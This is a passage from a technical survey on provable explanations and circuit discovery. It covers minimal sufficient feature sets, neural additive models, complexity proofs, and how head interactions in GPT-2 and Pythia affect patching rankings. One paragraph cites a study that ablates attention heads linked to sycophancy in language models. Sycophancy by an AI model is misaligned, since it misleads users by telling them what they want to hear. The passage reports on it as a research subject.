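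The complete input is always sufficient, so a useful explanation also has to be small. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if dropping any of its features makes it insufficient. It is cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer features.

The usual method, remove-and-verify, starts with every feature and tries to drop each one in turn. A feature stays out if the verifier proves that the remaining set is sufficient, and goes back in otherwise. One pass gives a subset-minimal set, because a feature needed in a larger set is still needed in a smaller one.

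The result of remove-and-verify depends on the order in which it tries the edges. Suppose the model in the five-edge example predicts "yes" when v is at least 5, and that each edge outside the explanation may be present or absent. Adding an edge never lowers v here, so the worst case for a set S is that all other edges are absent, and S is sufficient if v(S) is at least 5. In alphabetical order, remove-and-verify drops a, b and c and returns {d, g}, which scores exactly 5. In reverse order, it drops g and d and returns {a, b, c}, which scores 7 but would score 4 or less without any one of its edges. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only {d, g} is cardinally minimal.

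An explanation proved to be of minimum size may not be the only one, since {c, g} is just as small. Camburu also compares minimal sufficient sets with Shapley explanations and shows that sometimes neither fully shows how a model reached its decision.

Remove-and-verify needs one verifier query per feature, while a search for the smallest set may have to consider all 2ⁿ subsets. For neural networks in general, there is probably no efficient way to avoid that search. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding the smallest sufficient set is even harder than checking whether a given set is sufficient, which is already NP-hard.

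### Why additivity makes the problem easy

A neural additive model (NAM) gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Suppose an additive model predicts "yes" when its score F is at least 0. A feature's worst-case loss is the most that its term can fall when the feature varies within its range. Because the features vary independently and their terms add up, the worst total loss is the sum of the separate losses. A set of features is therefore sufficient exactly when the losses of all the features outside it add up to no more than the margin, F(x).

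To find the smallest sufficient set, we free features in order of increasing loss, as long as the sum of their losses stays within the margin, and keep the rest. For example, suppose the margin is 5 and the losses are 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. We can free the first three, for a total of 4.5, and keep two. If remove-and-verify first frees the feature whose loss is 4, it can then free only the one whose loss is 1, and keeps three.

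Sorting is exact because swapping a kept feature for one with a larger loss can only help, which is also why sorting finds the best top-k set in an additive model. This requires each feature to have its own range. If the features shared a limit on their total movement, they couldn't all reach their worst values together, and the sum would overstate the possible loss.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a practical method. The method needs only the order of the losses, so it avoids calculating each one exactly, which would take a lot of computation. It puts each loss in an interval and uses the verifier to halve the intervals until no two overlap. A binary search then finds the shortest run of features, starting from the top of the sorted list, that is sufficient. With 30 features, this last step takes about five queries to the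 full model.

Bassan and colleagues compared the method with remove-and-verify, which tried features either in a fixed order or starting with the least sensitive. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time.

| Dataset | Sorting by loss | Fixed order | Sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| CREDIT | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
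| FICO HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

They also tested whether the proofs were necessary by replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, because people usually interpret a NAM by plotting each feature's function at many sampled points. Sampling took only five to seven seconds and gave smaller explanations, with about three features each, but the verifier could confirm that only 31% of them were sufficient on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC. Sampling can miss a narrow dip in a feature's function and so leave out a feature that the explanation needs.

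### How interactions bring the difficulty back

Sorting edges by loss can fail when features interact. In the five-edge example, the intact score is 9 and the threshold is 5, so the margin is 4. The losses from removing one edge at a time are 4 for a and b, 0 for c and d, and 2 for g. Sorting would free c, d and g, whose losses add up to 2. But removing all three lowers the score by 5, so the remaining set {a, b} isn't sufficient.

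*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models between NAMs and unrestricted networks. These "any-order" NAMs are still sums, but each term can be a network that takes several features. The order of a model is the largest number of features in any term. The paper states that finding the smallest sufficient set is already as hard as in unrestricted networks at some fixed order, which doesn't depend on the model's total number of features.

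Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by difficulty. Problems in NP, at the first level, have "yes" answers that a computer can check quickly given the right evidence. For instance, one input that changes the prediction is enough to show that a set is insufficient. To show that a small sufficient set exists, we could present the set, but checking it means ruling out every change to the other features, which is itself a hard problem. A second-level problem of this kind is to decide whether some choice works against every response. Under standard assumptions, such problems can't be solved with polynomially many queries to a verifier, even one that answers instantly.

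The published proof has a gap because it starts from a problem whose conditions, as written, allow only a fixed number of variables, so a computer can solve it by trying every set. The theorem is still true, and a different construction proves it for terms with at most three features.

The construction uses a game that is a standard hard problem at the second level. One player sets some switches, and an opponent then sets the rest. The first player wins if any condition on a given list holds, where each condition specifies the positions of up to three switches. The model has an "on" feature and an "off" feature for each of the first player's switches, both equal to 1 in the input, and a single feature for each of the opponent's switches. It predicts "yes" if some condition holds and none of the first player's switches has both its features at 0.

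If the explanation can include only as many features as the first player has switches, it must fix exactly one feature per switch, which sets that switch's position. The other features can vary, as if the opponent controlled them. A sufficient set of this size is therefore a winning first move. Each condition is a term with at most three features, and the terms for the rule about pairs have only two.

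### Letting each term vary separately

Refaeli and colleagues found two ways to make the problem easier. One is to require a stronger guarantee. The ordinary test for sufficiency gives a missing feature the same value in every term that uses it. In a "strongly sufficient" set, the prediction must hold even if the missing feature has different values in different terms. This requirement also covers every case in which the values agree, so a strongly sufficient set is always sufficient, but the converse isn't true.

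Their example has three on/off features and the score f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃). The input is (1, 0, 1), and the explanation fixes x₁ and x₃. The terms then depend on x₂ as follows:

| x₂ | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is 1 for either value of x₂, so fixing x₁ and x₃ is sufficient. But if x₂ is 0 in f₁₂ and 1 in f₂₃, the sum is −4 and the prediction changes. The set is therefore not strongly sufficient, even though no real input could produce that score.

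This lets us add worst-case losses again, but there is now one loss for each term and each combination of its features that we free. In this example, freeing x₂ cannot lower f₁₂, which is already at its lower value, but it can lower f₂₃ by as much as 5. The total loss of 5 is more than the margin of 1.

Choosing the set is now an integer program. It has a 0-or-1 variable for whether each feature is kept and another for each combination of freed features in each term. It minimises the number of features kept, subject to the total loss staying within the margin. A model with 22 features and a term for every feature and every pair has 968 such combinations, including those in which no feature is freed.

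The verifier usually gives only a lower and an upper limit on each loss, so the method solves two versions of the program. The version with the upper limits gives a set that is certainly strongly sufficient. The version with the lower limits gives a minimum size for any strongly sufficient set. If the first set has that minimum size, it is provably the smallest. Otherwise, the verifier halves the uncertain intervals and the method solves both versions again. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the size of the model's description.

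The drawback is that the set may be larger than necessary. If we treat 4ab, 3c, 3d, −3cd and 2g in the five-edge example as separate terms, freeing c appears to reduce the total by 3, because c can be removed from 3c but kept in −3cd. With a margin of 4, we can then free only a and b, so the smallest strongly sufficient set is {c, d, g}, which has three edges instead of two.

### Merging the terms that share features

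The other solution requires sparse interactions, but it finds the smallest sufficient set in the ordinary sense. We draw a graph that joins two features if they appear in the same term, then merge all terms whose features are connected, directly or through a chain. No two merged terms share a feature, so varying each term separately no longer creates impossible inputs.

In the three-feature example, this produces a single term in which freeing x₂ adds no loss. In the five-edge example, it combines 3c, 3d and −3cd, and freeing one of c and d now adds no loss. The integer program can free a, b and c with a total loss of 4, and it returns the smallest set, {d, g}.

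This works only if the merged groups are small, because a group of s features has 2ˢ combinations to bound. If a model has a term for every pair of features, all the features merge into one group and the method loses its advantage.

### Nine tabular benchmarks

Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine public datasets with 8 to 30 features. For strong sufficiency, they trained dense models with a term for every feature and every pair. For the merging method, they trained sparse models with small groups. They again compared against remove-and-verify, in a fixed order and in order of sensitivity, with the same verifier. The table gives the average explanation size as a percentage of all features.

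| Dataset | Sparse: merging | Sparse: fixed order | Sparse: sensitivity | Dense: strong sufficiency | Dense: fixed order | Dense: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.5 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 45.2 | 52.8 |
| Bike Sharing | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 33.5 | 36.3 | 44.5 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| California Housing | 15.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 16.0 |
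| COMPAS | 19.7 | 31.5 | 23.7 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 39.9 |
| Diabetes | 8.8 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| German Credit | 31.3 | 66.3 | 54.8 | 64.9 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Heart Disease | 18.9 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 29.1 | 27.1 | 34.2 |
| HELOC | 21.1 | 55.2 | 62.3 | 38.4 | 72.0 | 77.5 |

In the sparse models, merging gave the smallest explanations on all nine datasets, as the theory predicts, and was the fastest on seven. On HELOC, merging kept about 5 of 22 features, while remove-and-verify kept 12 to 14. In the dense models, strong sufficiency gave the smallest sets on only four datasets but was the fastest on eight.

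Unfinished searches may explain part of the size difference, because many remove-and-verify runs reached the one-hour limit. On German Credit, the fixed-order version finished only 4 of 200 cases in the dense model. In the sparse models, the largest gaps were on German Credit and HELOC, where the fixed-order runs took about 50 minutes on average. On California Housing, where remove-and-verify took about ten seconds, the sensitivity order came within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

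VeriX+, a better remove-and-verify method, also closed the gap in explanation size on Adult. It tests whole blocks of features together, which takes fewer queries. In the dense model, its explanations averaged 25.5% of the features, compared with 25.7% for strong sufficiency. But VeriX+ took a median of 332 seconds and solved 7,562 of the 9,769 cases, while strong sufficiency took 18 seconds and solved 9,665.

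On the two smallest datasets, Refaeli and colleagues could also find the true minimum in the dense models by trying every set. It averaged 1.26 features on California Housing and 0.62 on Diabetes, compared with 1.57 and 0.82 for strong sufficiency.

An average below one means that some explanations were empty. On Breast Cancer, the sparse model's explanations averaged about half a feature out of 30, so more than half of them contained no features. This happens because the radius was only 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation for continuous features, and the empty set is sufficient if no change that small can alter the prediction. An empty explanation is a useful guarantee of the model's stability, but a doctor can't learn from it which measurements the prediction depended on.

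The sets grow when features can vary over a wider range. When Refaeli and colleagues let each continuous feature in Heart Disease take any value between its lowest and highest in the training data, the average set under strong sufficiency grew from 29% to 61% of the features. Remove-and-verify returned smaller sets, averaging 53.5%, but it took much longer and didn't always finish.

They also describe one patient from this dataset for whom their method found a strongly sufficient set of five features, while remove-and-verify returned eight. They conclude that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but the proof rules out only strongly sufficient sets of that size. A set of four or fewer features could still be sufficient in the ordinary sense.

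The guarantees apply only to models built as sums of small networks. Allowing interactions made these models somewhat more accurate. On California Housing, accuracy rose from 86.2% without interactions to 87.8% for the sparse model and 88.9% for the dense one, but on Heart Disease all three were equally accurate. Explanations soon became impractical to compute as interactions involved more features. On Bike Sharing, explaining a sparse model took four minutes on average with terms of up to two features and 15 minutes with up to three. With up to four, only 32% of the cases finished within about an hour.

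For an ordinary network, Refaeli and colleagues suggest detecting its main interactions and fitting a sparse model that includes only those. The proofs then apply to the sparse model, not to the original network. On Diabetes and Heart Disease, the merged groups had at most four features, and the method solved every case. The sparse models were about three percentage points less accurate than the original networks (72.7% against 75.3%, and 83.6% against 86.9%).

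### Guarantees for circuits

Finding circuits is also hard in theory, because even approximate answers to some basic circuit-finding problems are infeasible to compute in the worst case. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) introduced an easier target, the quasi-minimal circuit, which is faithful and contains at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful. To find one, we can list the components in any order and add them one at a time. The empty circuit is unfaithful and the full model is faithful, so at some point adding one component must turn an unfaithful circuit into a faithful one. A binary search finds such a point in about ten tests for 1,000 components.

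For circuits, remove-and-verify may not even give a subset-minimal result. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show this with a model that has two on/off inputs and six components. The output is the XOR of all six, meaning that it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | always 0 |

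The two copies of x₁ cancel, and so do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂. This means v₁ alone is a faithful circuit. But removing any single component except v₆ changes the output for some input, so remove-and-verify drops v₆ and keeps the other five, in whatever order it tries them. To find a smaller circuit, it would have to remove two or more components at once, such as v₂ and v₃.

This can't happen with sufficient sets of input features, because fixing more features only reduces what the others can do. But adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as adding v₂ to v₁ does here. Hadad and colleagues proved that this problem disappears under a stricter definition of faithfulness, which requires the circuit to match the model throughout a range of inputs, for any combination of values that the components outside the circuit could reach within that range. Adding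 a component then only removes possibilities that the proof already covered, so remove-and-verify gives a subset-minimal circuit.

Under the same condition, they can also search for the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose joint removal makes the model unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. In the five-edge example with a threshold of 5, removing a and g leaves a score of 3, so every sufficient set must contain a or g, and likewise b or g. Edge g alone meets both requirements but scores only 2. Blocking sets of three edges, such as {a, c, d} and {c, d, g}, then rule out every single edge and leave {c, g} and {d, g} as the only possible pairs. An incomplete list of blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

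Hadad and colleagues applied these ideas to small image-recognition networks, using blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs, the circuit from remove-and-verify was the same size as the lower bound, which proves it was the smallest possible.

They also compared circuits tested on sampled inputs with circuits that a verifier had proved faithful for all small changes to those inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the sampled circuits had 16.5 filters on average and the proven ones 19.2. Only 46.5% of the sampled circuits stayed faithful under all of these changes on CIFAR-10, and 9.5% did on TaxiNet, a dataset often used to test verifiers. The proofs took about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10, compared with less than a second for sampling, and current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

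## How far trained models depart from additivity

Interactions in trained models make rankings unreliable, searches long and proofs hard to compute, but only if they are large. The most detailed measurements are of attention heads in language models. On some tasks the interactions between heads are close to zero, and on others they are about as large as the effects of the heads themselves. Much of this difference depends on which corrupted prompt the researchers choose.

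### Four runs for one component

Vaidyanathan and colleagues divide a transformer into one component, M, and everything that bypasses it. There is always a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier results past every component and the other heads in the same layer also write to it. M and its bypass can each carry values from the normal prompt or from the corrupted one, which makes four possible runs:

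| M | Bypass | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| corrupted | corrupted | Y₀₀ |
| normal | corrupted | Y₁₀ |
| corrupted | normal | Y₀₁ |
| normal | normal | Y₁₁ |

Denoising M measures Y₁₀ − Y₀₀, its effect while the bypass stays corrupted. This is called the pure effect. Noising M measures Y₁₁ − Y₀₁, its effect while the bypass is normal. The difference between the two is the interaction:

Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀.

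This is the pairwise formula I(i, j) applied to M and its bypass. The noising effect is therefore the pure effect plus the interaction. The total change from the corrupted run to the normal run is the pure effect, plus the effect of switching only the bypass, plus the same interaction.

The interaction can be nearly as large as the pure effect. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task, head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is one of the name movers. Restoring its normal value in a corrupted run raises the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 2.575 logits. Corrupting it in a normal run (noising) lowers the lead by only 0.294, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this head hardly matters. The interaction is −2.281.

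### Distance and curvature

The size of the interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the model's internal values and how curved the rest of the computation is. To see why, let Ψ(z) be the output score that the rest of the model computes from z, the content of the residual stream after M has written to it. In the corrupted run, z equals z′. Switching M to its normal value adds a vector δ_M to z′, and switching the bypass adds δ_B.

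Now make both switches gradual by defining

g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + sδ_M + tδ_B),

where s and t each go from 0 to 1. The pure effect is the slope of g in the s direction, added up from s = 0 to s = 1 while t = 0. The noising effect is the same sum while t = 1. They differ only if the slope in s changes as t increases, and the mixed second derivative measures that change. Adding it up over all values of s and t gives

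interaction = ∫∫ ∂²g/∂s∂t ds dt = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over all the points that the gradual switches pass through. The interaction can't be larger than the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region.

For example, let Ψ(z) = z² for a single number z, with z′ = 0, δ_M = 2 and δ_B = 3. The four scores are 0, 4, 9 and 25, so the interaction is 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12. Multiplying the second derivative of z², which is 2, by the two changes also gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. Halving both changes would reduce the interaction to 3. If Ψ were a straight line, the interaction would be zero for changes of any size. It would also be zero if Ψ were curved but the effects of the two switches added.

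Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the values of six heads in GPT-2 Small from normal to corrupted, one head at a time. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the values had moved, as the formula predicts if the average curvature stays about the same.

Tan and colleagues' formula for two edges entering one component, d₁ᵀQd₂, uses the curvature at the intact input. Their exact version averages the curvature over all combinations of the two changes. Plain attribution patching has no such term, because it uses only the slope at one point. Integrated gradients can pick up some of the curvature, but still divide it among scores for individual edges.

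### Agreement between the two directions

If interactions were small, noising and denoising would rank the heads in nearly the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings across all heads, using exact patching so that errors in gradient estimates couldn't affect the result:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects, same names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
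| Gender bias | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects, all names replaced | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects, all names replaced | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how similar the two prompts are. In the agreement task, the prompts differ by one word that changes from singular to plural, so δ_M and δ_B are both small. But the pattern depends on how far the change moves the model's internal values, and similar wording doesn't guarantee a small move. The year task changes only the last two digits of one year, and its correlation is about 0.5.

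The lowest correlations may overstate the problem. A rank correlation gives the order of irrelevant heads as much weight as the order of important ones, and larger models probably have more irrelevant heads. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, GPT-2 Medium has 384 and GPT-2 XL has 1,200. The top of a ranking can also stay the same despite large interactions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), for example, reports patching components on 71 pairs of prompts. The attention block in layer 24 ranked first under both noising and denoising, although noising had a much larger effect in the top attention layers.

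Choosing similar prompts can keep interactions small, but it also changes what the experiment can find. When the indirect-object prompts differ only by swapped names, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. These heads help the model detect a repeated name, and both prompts contain one. When the corrupted prompt has three different names, one of the same heads ranks second. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a model and a wide range of changes for confirming a circuit. By the curvature formula, interactions should tend to be larger when researchers confirm a circuit than when they explore a model.

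### The indirect-object circuit

The published circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small is a good test case because the researchers who found it removed groups of heads together instead of relying on scores for individual heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, replacing all the names in each corrupted prompt. The table gives the effects in logits, followed in brackets by each head's rank from most helpful to most harmful.

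| Head | Role | Pure effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |

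Noising underrates heads whose contribution shrinks when the rest of the model is working. Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, and they fall from ranks 4–12 by pure effect to 15–128 by noising. Some of the largest drops occur only because the ranking uses signed effects. L9H6 ranks 142nd because corrupting it helps the model, but it would rank ninth by absolute value, which attribution patching uses. L9H0 would still rank low because its noising effect is close to zero.

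Ranking heads by pure effect, which leaves the interaction out of each head's score, is also unreliable because it ranks a different group of heads too low. Nine heads early in the circuit help detect the repeated name, and noising places all of them in the top 26. The pure-effect ranking places only one of them there, L5H5, in 19th place. These heads affect the output only through later heads, and restoring one of them while the others stay corrupted has almost no effect.

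A head's interaction with the rest of the model also doesn't show which other heads it depends on. Removing the three name movers barely changes the effects of three of the four backups that resemble them, even though all four have negative interactions, which would suggest that they matter more once the name movers are gone. Other backups change more, with L10H2's effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31 and L11H2 switching from lowering the correct name's lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Measuring these changes requires removing both the name movers and the backups.

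The interactions remain large for whole sets of heads. Corrupting the 26 circuit heads lowers the correct name's lead by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 heads lowers it by 1.44. In an additive model, corrupting all 144 would lower it by 6.19, but the actual loss is 3.68, less than for the circuit alone. The same was true for 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The 118 outside heads raise the lead by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by about 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted, so no fixed score for that group could have the right sign in both cases.

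These interactions are spread unevenly over the model. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and backups together had an effect of 1.30, while their eleven separate effects added up to only 0.67. The effects of removing a random set of heads of the same size were roughly additive, so a test on randomly chosen heads could make GPT-2 Small look additive. Similarly, the 2.62% change that Kadu and colleagues measured at one connection doesn't rule out large interactions elsewhere.

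The same happens on a smaller scale when the model completes a range of years. Removing the MLP block in layer 1 worsens the score by 0.374 and removing the one in layer 2 worsens it by 0.517, but removing both worsens it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum.

### Compensation without curvature

When researchers remove an important component, later ones often make up for part of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) presents evidence for a simpler mechanism than a dormant backup switching on, which would require a strongly curved response.

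Researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the correct answer. The researchers moved these core neurons in steps from their normal value to the value they take on the opposite statement. At each step, they measured the contributions of 81 later units, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

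As the core's signal was removed, 68 of the 81 contributions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a dormant backup's would stay flat and then jump. Of those 68, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two further steps with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The opposing units were already working against the core in the intact model, and removing the core's signal weakened that opposition. The same pattern appeared in seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, and all seven opposed the core. The pattern held only within the normal range of the core's values. In models with two core neurons, small changes to both sometimes had more effect than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests some curvature.

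A straight-line response doesn't make the model additive, though. Suppose a core component adds 3 to the score directly, and a later component reads the core's output and subtracts 1:

| Components kept | Score |
|---|---|
| both | 2 |
| core only | 3 |
| later component only | 0 |
| neither | 0 |

Removing the core lowers the score by 2, and removing the later component raises it by 1. If these effects were additive, removing both would lower the score by 1, but it falls by 2. The two components interact because one feeds into the other, even though no nonlinear function is involved.

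In this example, noising and denoising both give the core an effect of 2 and the later component an effect of −1. Perfect agreement between the two directions therefore doesn't prove that the effects of several components add up. The correlation of 0.996 on subject–verb agreement shows that each head's effect depends little on whether the bypass is normal or corrupted. A ranking needs the sum of the heads' scores to predict the effect of a whole set, and the correlation doesn't show that it does.

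### Larger language models

The falling correlations in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL suggest that interactions matter more in larger models, but measurements of compensation seem to suggest the opposite. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that retrieve the correct name from six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They compared the models at a point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits to the correct name's lead.

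In the smallest model, the other components more than made up for the loss, leaving the lead 0.05 above its original value. In the largest, 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained. One reason is that small models contain heads that lower the correct name's logit, and these heads lower it less when the name's signal weakens. They reduced the lead by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest. By comparison, Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier estimate that backup components restore about 70% of a lost contribution.

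The largest model compensates less, but it isn't necessarily closer to additive, because a net response can be small when many responses cancel. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the other attention heads restored only 0.07 logits in total, but holding the main responding heads at their normal output increased the loss by 0.30. Accounting for 90% of the helpful response took 34 heads in that model and one head in the 1-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues suggest cancellation as a possible explanation but haven't tested it. Compensation can also be linear, as the two-component example shows, so its size doesn't measure curvature.

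Results from other tasks vary even within one study. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined attention heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Removing six of these heads together had only 17% to 24% of the summed effect of removing each one alone. With ten heads, the ratio was 96% for one kind of sycophancy and 127% to 148% for two others. Heads that depend on each other in sequence, or that push in opposite directions, would explain the low ratio better than the paper's interpretation, which is that heads compensate for each other. If they did, removing a head and its backup together should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

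*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports similar variation between models. Removing the five attention heads in each model that most clearly followed repeated sequences destroyed 3.6% of the related gain in performance in GPT-2 Large and 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium, but up to 63.7% in another model. These five heads belong to a larger group. In the four models where the five mattered on their own, the loss from removing them plus the loss from removing the rest of the group was well over the loss from removing the whole group together.

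SPEX and ProxySPEX fitted the model's output better than additive functions did when the features were words or sentences in a prompt, but mostly on prompts with about half the features present.

### Circuits known in advance

Researchers can't check a predicted circuit against the truth in an ordinary language model, so they also build transformers whose circuits they know. Tan and colleagues used such models to test whether information about neighbouring edges helps identify a circuit.

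Tan and colleagues' method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a graph neural network on transformers with known circuits and then applies it to new ones. In the version they selected, each edge between transformer components becomes a node in a new graph, linked to the edges that can come directly before or after it. Each node's features include the values its edge carries on the normal and corrupted prompts and the gradients of the output. Message passing lets the score for one edge depend on information about other edges. They trained the network on 25 combinations of model and task and tested it on 16 others.

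The median AUROC (the same measure as AUC) was 0.946 with message passing and 0.926 without. The difference was larger when the predicted circuit could contain no more edges than the true one. In that case, the median share of chosen edges that were correct was 53% with message passing and 38% without. A second evaluation used every possible cut-off instead of ten fixed circuit sizes and selected a different version of the GNN. In that evaluation, removing message passing lowered the median AUROC from 0.945 to 0.858.

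This is some evidence that relationships between edges matter, but it doesn't measure interaction. An edge may be more likely to belong to a circuit if the edges next to it do, which would help the GNN even if every effect were additive. Tan and colleagues also say that their test doesn't show why message passing helps.

Methods that give each edge a separate score did just as well. A version of PGExplainer reached 0.950. Its small network scores each edge from the transformer's weights, without exchanging information between edges, although it learns by masking many edges together. EAP-IG had the highest median. With every cut-off included, PGExplainer fell to 0.887, while EAP-IG scored 0.975 and plain attribution patching 0.960.

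However, the benchmark may favour separate scores. Its circuits come from short programs that the compiler Tracr can translate directly into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these compiled programs and found no interaction between any component and its bypass in 99 of them. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

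This is because the compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines a component's output with something else the corrupted prompt also changes, such as when it compares two counts. Even in the 99 programs, two steps can interact when one feeds the other, as in the two-component example.

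Tan and colleagues tested transformers trained to carry out the same computations as the compiled ones, but with more natural weights. This training may have introduced interactions that the compiled versions lack. The trained models are still simpler than GPT-2, because their circuits come from short programs and they have no layer normalization, the rescaling step that makes the components of ordinary transformers depend on one another's outputs. Good results for separate scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence about language models trained on ordinary text.

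### Measurements that could settle the question

Comparable measurements for GNNs seem to be missing. The edge-gradient study tested how the output changes with one edge's weight, not whether the effects of several edges are additive. The curved outputs it found don't rule out additivity, because one edge's effect can be nonlinear without any interaction between edges.

The method of Muschalik and colleagues could fill this gap for the GNNs it covers. Its results for a molecule determine the score of every possible set of atoms. One could use those scores to calculate how well the best additive function fits, and how much lower its top k atoms score than the best set of k. Repeating this for a few hundred molecules would show whether interactions usually change which atoms are chosen or only change the scores.

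Exact answers aren't possible for language models, but the four-run test is practical. For each pair of prompts, GPT-2 Small needs two shared runs and two more per head, or 290 in total. Measuring the interaction between every two heads would take another 10,296 runs. Researchers could repeat the test with increasingly different corrupted prompts and in models of several sizes, and report the interactions as a share of the largest effects. This would show how much of the variation in the published figures comes from the prompts and how much from the models.

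Even those results wouldn't be enough to judge rankings, because a small circuit is far from the intact model. A better test would start from a small circuit that works, since nearly all random small circuits would fail completely. Researchers could remove each edge from the circuit and from the intact model, and measure how much the score falls in each case. They could also measure how much each promising edge outside the circuit contributes to the score in both settings. If edges ranked by their effects in the circuit and in the intact model came out in largely the same order across many tasks, a single ranking would be adequate even in a model with large interactions. Otherwise, researchers would need to measure each edge's effect again as the circuit changes. For a circuit of 1,000 edges, the removals would take about 2,000 runs per prompt.

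## Whether choosing combinations gives better explanations

Large interactions would make individual edge scores unreliable, but searching for combinations wouldn't necessarily give better explanations. A search that optimises a faithfulness score will usually do well on that score, as RC-Explainer and EiG-Search did. To show that combinations are better explanations, we need evidence other than the score the search optimised.

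### Optimising the measure

Zhou and Shah (2022) argue in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that if researchers accept a measure as the test of a good explanation, it is reasonable to search directly for the explanation that does best on it.

They used two common measures of word rankings. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the model's output as words are removed in order of importance. Sufficiency is the average shortfall from the full output as words are added to an empty input in the same order, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is the average of v(S) − v(N∖S) over the top-k sets S of every size. Their beam search builds a ranking one word at a time to maximise this difference.

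They tested the search on a sentiment classifier, with sentences of 19 words on average:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting each word | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Beam search, width 1 | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.697 |
| Beam search, width 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |

The beam search was also faster than LIME. It took 0.38 seconds per sentence with a width of 1 and 4.37 seconds with a width of 100, while LIME took 4.75 seconds.

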